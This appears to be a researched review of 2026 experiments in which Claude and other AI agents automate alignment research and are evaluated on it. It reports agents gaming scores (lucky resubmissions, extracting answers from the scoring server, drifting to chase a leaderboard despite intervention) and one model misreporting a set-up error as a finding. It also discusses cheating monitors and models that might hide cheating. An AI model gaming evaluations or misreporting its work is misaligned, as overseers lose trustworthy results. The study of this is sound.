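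The reason the agents converge is less clear. They were copies of one model, and they read each other's posts. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of idea generation by groups of agents, attributes convergence mostly to the second cause, the way agents are connected and influence one another. But when Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a pool of ideas before any agent had started work, that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. More sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. This suggests that Claude favours some ideas from the start. Isolating the agents might help, but would not be enough, and it would have a drawback, because the agents did best when they could freely browse all of one another's findings.

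People did more in this research than suggest directions, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks was their only meaningful role. They also picked the problem, cleaned the data, built the scoring system and caught the agents gaming it.

### Other data and a larger model

A method can score well because it suits one set of questions, so the researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on the mathematics and coding questions. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not to change the methods.

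| | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading method | Not stated | 0.75 | Made the student worse |

The best method's score fell by half on coding, to 0.47, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method relied on what the student could do before any training, and the student was much weaker at judging programs than mathematics. The agents' methods grew more complicated at first, but scores kept rising after the complexity levelled off, so the agents had not simply piled up tricks to fit the chat questions.

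In a harder test, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sells, using the company's training systems and a set of questions about which replies are more helpful. The best version gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The method measures the untrained student's preference between the two replies in each pair, estimates how reliable the teacher is on similar pairs, and combines the two. Suppose the teacher labels reply A as better and is right 70% of the time on similar pairs. If the student gives A only a 10% chance of being better, the combined chance is about 21%, and the method changes the label to B. If the student gives A a 50% chance, the combined chance is 70%, and the label stays the same. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained student's preferences on the company's data were too weak to correct many labels, which helps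 explain the failure. They suspect that asking for an immediate A or B was a poor way to measure those preferences, and that letting the student reason first might have worked better.

Anthropic says the method tried in production was the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that scored 0.78. Their account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results then "vanished in production". That is true of the one method tried. But so far there is no sign that any of the agents' methods works on a large model, and a company can't use a training method that works only on small ones.

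### How the agents gamed the score

The agents often raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents used the scoring server's replies to work out a few correct answers. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and built on whichever scored best.

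None of the researchers had predicted any of this, although they had tried hard to remove shortcuts from the data. When they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. Testing on questions from different sources didn't catch the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because the same shortcuts worked on those questions too. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact have since reported seeing agents chase scores in other settings.

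Anthropic found and disqualified the gamed entries, and says the result stands. Luck is harder to deal with than simple cheating that somebody has noticed, because choosing the best of many attempts is also a normal part of research. Suppose chance moves a method's PGR by about 0.03 in either direction on each run. The best of 10 runs will then look about 0.05 better than the method really is, and the best of 1,000 about 0.10 better. Luck on that scale would inflate the agents' result but could not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The score of 0.94 on mathematics is also good evidence that most of the improvement was real.

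Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test more like practice material. The harm this does depends on what agents see and what people tell them to do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude agents eight machine-learning tasks. Some agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, and they did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. But when agents had the test data itself and instructions to get the highest score at all costs, their results were often misleading. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on data the agents had never seen.

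The nine agents were between these two conditions, because they could not see the answers but could get unlimited exact scores. Bertran and colleagues also offer a way to check such results, which is to reduce a method to a prompt of at most a few dozen words and have a fresh agent rebuild it without access to the test. A real improvement usually remains in the rebuilt method, whereas one that depends on quirks of the test data disappears.

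### Is designing evaluations the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They argue that agents can come up with ideas and test them if people can find scores that agents can raise without cheating or fitting one dataset too closely. Anthropic adds that agents may not need a good sense of which ideas are promising, because they can cheaply try so many.

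The experiment supports this for problems that already have a good score. It can't show how many alignment problems could be given one, though Chen, Wen and Kirchner later set agents to work on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are not as neat. It also says the agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists. Kirgis and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or the UK's AI Security Institute, make a similar criticism of this type of experiment. They argue that agents can improve a score step by step but can't use that process to choose which hypotheses to consider or to decide what evidence would settle a question.

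A month before the study appeared, David Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck had shifted from carrying out research to turning vague worries about AI into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. He thought AI could suggest ways to make a worry precise, but people still had to judge whether the precise version captured the original worry, and he did not expect that to change within 18 months.

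Africa and the Anthropic researchers are describing much the same work. Before agents can reduce flattery, for example, people must decide how it differs from deserved praise, then build a test that a model can't pass by being rude to everyone. This is conceptual research, which Carlsmith thinks people are bad at judging. It may be the hardest part, though the term "designing evaluations" makes it sound like a technical chore left over after agents have taken over the real research. The work also continues after the test is built. Because the agents in this experiment cheated, people had to keep inspecting their methods to find out whether the scores meant anything.

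Experience in other fields suggests that checking results will also take a lot of time. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science with no ideas from people and no overall score. Within weeks the agents had written so much that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate they would need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. A good score would remove much of this burden, but nobody has one for the kind of open question their agents were working on.

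Wen and colleagues released their code and data, but no outside group appears to have published a replication. A replication would be useful, particularly with different models and a final test that the agents could use only once.

Anthropic also chose this problem because, if agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked everywhere, developers could use it to train agents to judge work that has no clear score, such as the quality of a research plan. People's unreliable judgments would be the weak labels. The uneven results on coding and on Sonnet 4 show that the agents haven't found such a method yet. It would also be hard to know if they had, because researchers need a ceiling from a model trained on correct labels to calculate a PGR, and nobody has a large set of judgments of research plans known to be correct.

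## Automated fixes for ten alignment failures, August 2026

Many of the faults that companies want to remove from their models already have public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with fixed scoring. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used such benchmarks to test whether agents could fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. The April experiment had covered a single training problem. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced a few such faults with little human help.

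The agents in the August study ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small, openly available models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, the researchers picked a model whose test scores left plenty of room for improvement.

### From an idea to a score

Four Claude agents first searched the literature on a fault and wrote a survey of known methods. Five other agents, all Opus 4.8, then worked on that fault in parallel. Each one read the survey and the latest results, searched the web and chose a method. Before training anything, it wrote a short paper describing the method and why it should work. The system then locked the paper so the agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the result.

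Another copy of Claude compared the paper with the code and rejected any method that broke the rules. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark questions and from having Claude or any larger model write the training examples. Without the second rule, an agent could have taught a small model to imitate Claude. That would not help a developer whose most capable model has the fault, because there is no better model to imitate.

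The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the small model. A separate program scored the result and shared it, along with the code, with all five agents. The search stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores levelled off. By then the five agents had usually tried about 150 methods. They handed in trained models and never saw the test questions, which ruled out some of the shortcuts agents had found in April.

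### How the score works

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each of them, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed three-quarters of the gap. The formula resembles the PGR used in April, but here the ceiling is a perfect score, and nobody knows whether a model this small can reach one.

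The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three results and taking the cube root.

| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A method that does not improve one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others, so an agent gains little from exploiting the quirks of a single test.

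Training can also make a model harmless by making it useless, so every method had to pass tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. This check was weak because it rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on one of the tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose about 11 points and still pass.

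Some models lost nearly that much. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the best safety score, lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse. They first wrote that the methods preserved general capability and later changed this to "largely preserving". Anthropic was less careful in its summary, writing that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

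### Results on the ten failures

| Failure | What the tests look for | Gap closed | Size of the larger model also tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% | 2 times |
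| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what the model writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action for a needless advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | 40% | 2.7 times |
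| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

The agents made progress on all ten failures, but the percentages can't be used to rank them by difficulty because the tests and models differ from row to row.

Each fault also had a held-out test that no agent saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The one for prompt injection moved from plain text to a model using tools, while the one for power seeking only used new games from a benchmark the agents had already been working on. The improvements also carried over to the larger models, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

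The researchers used the held-out results to choose which methods to test further, so those results slightly overstate how well the chosen methods work. The audits with Petri are better evidence because the researchers did not use them to choose anything. In these audits, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

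The improvement varied a great deal. Petri's judge scored behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, the winning method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A mid-ranked method did about as well in the deception audit, at 5.4. The agents may therefore have spent the second half of their search raising benchmark scores without making the model much more honest. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods on each of two faults, which they consider too few to be sure.

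### Optimising a single test

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, the researchers gave one team a single test for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two tests the team had not seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and −12% on the other, where the model got worse. Chen and colleagues also plotted a third unseen test, on which the method closed 69%. A method found this way can therefore generalise, but nobody could have known in advance which tests it would generalise to.

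The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best method on tests the team had not seen, the average change was close to zero.

Many of the methods that scored well in the jailbreak experiment made the model refuse more requests of every kind. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers checked for this and rejected such methods.

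The same problem limited two much larger runs, one on a model with 32 billion parameters and the other on a model with 72 billion. In each, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one. Fixing one behaviour seldom made another much worse. But on the smaller model, the best method that passed every check scored only 22 on the researchers' combined measure. The best method overall scored 48 and failed because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 were at least partly for this reason.

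These runs show that the agents can work on bigger models and on several faults at once. They are weaker evidence that the fixes generalise, because the agents optimised Petri scores directly and Petri was therefore no longer an independent test.

### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the central concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The researchers implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

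The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

| Failure | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14.5 |
| Deception | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 7.4 |
| Social bias | 6.7 |
| Power seeking | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | 2.8 |
| Reward hacking | 0 |

The average includes three faults on which every human idea either scored zero or failed the capability check. On the other four faults, the agents took 8.6 hours.

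These hours are for a team of five agents, counted from the team's first idea. The researchers estimated that using the model cost $4 per agent-hour, so 6.4 hours cost about $128, plus processors. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

As in April, the people had a harder version of the task. They submitted each proposal without running it and could not revise it after seeing the score. The agents got a score for every attempt and could read everyone else's results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, so it includes some luck, whereas people submitted one to seven ideas per fault.

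The number of attempts probably matters a lot. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, but the best closed about 68%. With a spread that wide, more ideas would probably have produced a better one. Anthropic highlighted 85% for the agents against 20% for people, but the 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the human ideas. Comparing the best with the best gives 82% for the agents and 68% for people.

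The winning ideas on deception were also very similar. Both started from the observation that the small model often answers a plain question correctly but gives a false answer under pressure, for example when a user offers money for a different answer. Both recorded the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. The human idea focused on questions where pressure had changed the model's answer. The agents' method added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the first and correct the second, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything.

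A person had thought of the same basic approach, so the agents' advantage here seems to come from testing and refining it many times. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. They do not treat the result as a direct contest between agents and people.

### Whether human starting ideas help

The researchers also ran 30 new searches that each began with one of the human ideas. The agents had to try the idea as written and then improve it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. These searches did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

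Giving each agent in a team a different human idea did not help either. On jailbreaks, the researchers ran seven teams with five different ideas each, seven with one shared idea and seven with none. The teams with five ideas began with a wider range of methods, but this variety was gone after about 20 attempts. All the teams ended up concentrating on much the same kind of method, and those without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

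This seems to conflict with the April result, in which a team with human suggestions scored much higher than one without. The August finding deserves more weight because it is based on many teams, while the April comparison had only one team in each condition. But the tasks also differ, and early guidance may matter more for weak-to-strong supervision, a less settled problem, than for faults with a large literature.

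The agents also relied on human ideas throughout, because they read the published research before they started. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known technique, which trains a model on those of its own answers that did not flatter the user. The experiment shows that the agents did not need a new suggestion from an expert, but not how they would do on a problem that nobody has written about.

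The researchers tried forcing the agents to be more original by rejecting any method that another model judged too obvious. Someone who saw only the benchmark scores would have preferred the wrong method. On power seeking, the more original method did no better on the benchmarks but much better in the Petri audit. The one for sycophancy did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit, where the trained model was barely better than the untrained one.

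### Cheating

After each search, Claude read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, to check for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Less often, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to pass off a forbidden method as an acceptable one. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its fault, but none of the cheating attempts became a method that the study reports.

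The 2.4% rate counts only the cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much it missed. The figure may therefore overstate any progress since April, when the researchers were surprised by how often their agents gamed the score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The company warns that this may not hold for future models, and a model that deliberately hid its cheating would be harder to catch.

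### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of Leike's plan, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. They asked it to fix the ten faults in a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). The checkpoint had received some early training that included alignment data, but not most of the alignment training that Anthropic gives its products.

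Sonnet 5 could write training examples but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own alignment procedure.

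That comparison favours Sonnet 5. Anthropic's procedure has to shape a model's behaviour in far more situations than these ten faults cover, and a few thousand examples aimed at ten known faults might leave many others in place. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same audit score that the researchers used to compare the two models, and they report no held-out test.

The two models were also close in ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many capability tests, Sonnet 5, the later release, scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The trial shows that a model can improve a slightly stronger one when it has a good test to work with. Leike's plan also depends on the next steps, where the gap may be wider and the tests less reliable.

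The result is still more encouraging than the unsuccessful trial on Sonnet 4 in April. Sonnet 5 searched for a solution on the large model itself. This costs more per attempt but avoids transferring a method from tiny models to a large one.

### What "well-characterized" leaves out

The researchers did not test whether any of the fixes survive further training. Companies train their models heavily with reinforcement learning on programming and other long tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most. If a fix wore off during that training, the developer would need to know that it had, and would have to repeat the fix or apply it later.

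The paper was first called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the study better. A failure is well characterised when people have noticed it, agreed on what it is and built tests that detect it. For this study, the researchers also had to check the tests, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each benchmark before accepting it. The agents started only after people had done all this work.

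The study also uses narrow definitions. "Deception" means that a model says something it knows is false when a user pressures it. The researchers treat lying because of instructions as a different fault, and they deliberately chose a held-out test that did not cover it. Misleading developers in pursuit of a hidden goal is even further from what the agents worked on. Closing 82% of the deception gap is therefore little evidence that the agents could fix either of these other faults.

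Some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare. Others may show up only when a model has been working on its own for days. Researchers might be able to build tests for some of these, but the agents would get far fewer attempts. If each experiment took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need about three months to try 150 methods. The study also leaves out work that has no agreed test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this is the work in which reviewers are most likely to miss an agent's mistakes.

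## Research without a reliable score: Arcadia Impact's runs and two unpublished questions

In much of alignment research, most of the work is choosing a question, noticing if its premise is wrong and judging whether the answer matters. In the August study, people had done this work before the agents began. Several groups gave agents work of this kind in 2026, and the agents did much worse at it than at raising scores. A lack of new ideas can't fully explain this, because AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics that same year.

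### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gives a task to four to six Claude agents and lets them work for about 16 hours. The agents submit findings, each with a hypothesis and a result, and can read one another's submissions. A run produces a couple of hundred submissions. The system scores each one on a test the agents can't see and posts the scores on a leaderboard. The team has described three runs, which differed a lot in how well the score measured what the researchers wanted.

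In one, the agents had to teach a model invented bundles of concepts. If a bundle joins red, dogs and triangles, a model that has learned it should supply the triangle when given only the other two. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well, but a closer look showed that some agents had drifted from the task. One stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another decided that the practice score was uninformative and worked directly on the hidden one. A third concluded that the hidden score was mostly noise, then made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result.

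The cheating was minor, and the run still produced useful work, but the researcher could not have detected the cheating from the rising scores. The team also suspects that someone who already thinks a run went well will ask an AI to search the logs for evidence that it did, and will find some.

In another run, the agents looked for a way to make a trained behaviour survive further training. The score was far too easy, and they reached the top of it at once. Although nobody had told them what to do in that case, each started building harder tests, and they used these to improve their methods until they had one that worked. Arcadia's researchers consider this by far the most successful of the three runs. When they repeated it with one agent fewer, the agents again saw that the score was useless, built harder tests and tried much the same methods.

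The researchers think the agents did better because they could no longer optimize the score and were free to work toward its purpose. That may be right, but the agents already knew from the original test what to measure. They only had to measure it under harsher conditions, which is much easier than deciding what to measure.

The remaining task had no natural score. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are absorbing Claude's opinions by talking to it, and an AI judge scored each version on several qualities. After about 150 submissions, little had changed except the post's wording and sentence order. The agents had quickly worked out how the judge graded and noticed that its scores varied by chance, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score. The researchers stepped in and asked for proper research, but the agents mostly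 stuck to their original instructions to maximise the score.

A second attempt with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions ended the same way. Both groups even found the same main piece of evidence, the share of a popular testing tool's changes that Claude had written. In the April experiment, copies of one model tended to converge on the same ideas, and here two different models from the same company did too.

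This run doesn't show that agents can't do such work. After restarting with an empty memory, one agent stopped resubmitting its rivals' posts and began analysing data from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. The competition seems to have been at least part of the problem. The researchers also think they may have encouraged gaming by fixing the conclusion in advance, since the agents could have inferred that nobody much cared whether it was true.

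A reader of Arcadia's account had told Claude that its real goal was to do well on a hidden test and that the visible score was only a stand-in. Claude's last 13 submissions were still versions of one program with different random settings.

### Asking an agent what it is working on

The researchers discovered most of this through "check-ins". Partway through a run, they copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what it is trying to do and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A second model compares the answer and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher intended, then gives a rating from 0 to 100, where 0 means the agent is trying only to do well on the measurement.

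Agents can lie in a check-in, so the researchers warn against relying on it too heavily, although the answers have been surprisingly frank so far. A reader pointed out that the question about competition is itself a strong hint, so a low rating may partly reflect the question. The reader thought the submissions were better evidence because they show what agents did, and suggested looking for moments when agents' actions differ from their reports.

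Even so, the check-ins revealed gaming in the run that had seemed to go well and stretches of real work in the second essay run, which the researcher had dismissed entirely.

The submissions are hard to read because the agents' language always became less intelligible as a run went on. After many hours on one problem, an agent describes its work largely in labels for its own earlier experiments, so a person would have to reconstruct much of the run to understand a single title. This also happened in the successful run, where the agents seemed to be doing sensible things but the researchers still had to confirm it.

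One reader suggested that agents submit written instructions instead of a finished solution. A separate agent would follow the instructions, and the system would score what it built. The instructions would have to be clear enough for the second agent, so a person could probably follow them too. This resembles the check Bertran and colleagues used to test whether an improvement was real. Submitting instructions would help with methods, but less with an essay, where the text is the whole product.

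### Two questions with unpublished answers

An AI judge that gives noisy scores is a poor way to grade open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues found better judges in researchers who had already spent months on the question being studied. They approached two teams that had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made them public, gave each team's central question to an agent, and asked that team to review the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the papers aren't public.

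One of the questions, which is close to alignment, is whether researchers can break a chatbot's character down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. This matters for safety because a model's character affects, for instance, how readily it games its rewards. The other question is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy had dropped, but not when the data had changed harmlessly.

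Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had five days, later extended to six. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for processors. They could browse the web, delegate work to subagents and get comments from AI reviewers. They did nearly all the engineering without help, including surveying the literature, repairing processors that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed before the experiment had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

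The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on character 2 and the one on tables 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. NeurIPS rejects most human papers too, so the low scores and both reviewers' confidence are more informative than the rejections. They objected to small or artificial datasets and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. They also found the writing nearly impossible to understand, even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked both agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Christiano had argued that a reviewer can always reject unclear work and ask for something clearer, but these agents apparently couldn't write clearly even when asked.

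The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agent studying character settled on an approach after five of its 42 planned hours of exploration. The other tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model offered no advantage for building such an alarm. One of the authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

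An experiment may fail because the idea is wrong or because the experiment was too weak to show that it works. Suppose that two of six approaches would work, but a quick test of a working approach succeeds 30% of the time. An agent that drops each approach after one failed test will discard both working approaches 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With a larger experiment that succeeds 80% of the time, that risk falls to 4%.

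The agents could have afforded larger experiments. The agent studying character used just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

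### Good criticism that changed little

Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that received only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts.

| Paper | Human expert's objection | The agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The main traits seemed hand-picked | Called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
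| Character | One measure might be circular | Asked how a fixed list of words could measure wordiness and not topic |
| Tables | A few failed signals don't prove that none exist | Said the same about six hand-designed statistics |
| Tables | It made no original contribution | Called the work off-the-shelf and weak |

The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. They reran experiments and made small changes of direction, but neither started over, though they had the time and could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. The serious objections arrived with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight.

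They also gave too much weight to the most lenient source of advice, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on this tool alone. The paper also concludes that computing power isn't the bottleneck for automated research, which fits the unspent budgets.

It also isn't clear how good the agents' stricter reviewer was. It reviewed only bad papers and rejected them, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. To find out, researchers would have to give it good papers too.

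A clearer standard might help agents plan their research. Deng (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving*, had agents turn a vague research task into a list of specific criteria before they began, then use the list to guide and revise their work. Scores rose by 2 to 3 points on one benchmark and by about 17 points on 20 tasks from another. But the agents in the shadow evaluation already had a standard and a reviewer applying it. They lacked a better plan once the reviewer had shown that the first one was failing.

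Kirgis and colleagues wondered whether the agent software was to blame, so they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This run improved on the earlier one by finding a real dataset to work with. But the model spent most of its $3,000 budget trying out hypotheses and ran out of money after about two days, before it could test its best one properly. They also asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, to improve the original software. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and fixed none of the main problems.

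Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had their own preferred answer. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers required the agents to produce a paper, with no option of reporting that they had nothing worth publishing, and this may have pushed one agent towards its negative conclusion. A human team would have had much longer than six days. More time might have helped the agents less than it seems, though, since one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

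The agents were honest about their results, as far as Kirgis and colleagues could tell. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and in five cases the main agent caught a subagent misreporting something. Arcadia's agents had a leaderboard and instructions to maximise a score, while these agents had a research question and a reviewer. Poor research judgment and gaming the score therefore seem to be separate problems, and removing the score fixes only the gaming.

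In the paper on character, the agent also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which bears on the insecure-code experiment. The reviewers thought this result was potentially interesting, so even a poor paper may contain something worth following up.

One of those reviewers was David Africa, who had said the main bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions. Here people had already made the questions precise, and the agents still failed. Besides posing a question and running experiments, somebody has to decide what would count as a good answer and whether the evidence so far is good enough, and the agents were bad at both.

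### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. People grade the output by the standard they would apply to an employee. Only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

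Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six recent models. None of them met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. This is much the same list of weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues had found in older models. It may also have something to do with an October test in which agents got at most 15% of the benefit of a recent human invention, as Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

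A model that scores 82% may still be far from ready to take over this work, because the criteria it missed may be the hardest ones. But the models are improving at some of it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a bad sign for any plan to have AI judge research when there is no score. A developer who used such a model to choose between an agent's proposal and a researcher's would tend to get the agent's, even if the researcher's was better.

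### 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems

The same kind of model performs very differently in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

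A minority of these results came from finding a counterexample, a single case that disproves a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the share was also about a fifth in a set of 372 problems that OpenAI released on 6 October.

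The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that he thought could hardly be more different. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called both solutions "deeply creative". Another of the papers ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in part of the region where they were still possible. It describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together.

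In a third example, OpenAI's model succeeded by changing the approach. In 1970 mathematicians established that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to know if the same was true for fractions, but got stuck trying to define the whole numbers among the fractions with a particular type of formula. Leech and colleagues explain that OpenAI's model proved the result for fractions without that step. The agents in the shadow evaluation failed to give up the obvious route and find another.

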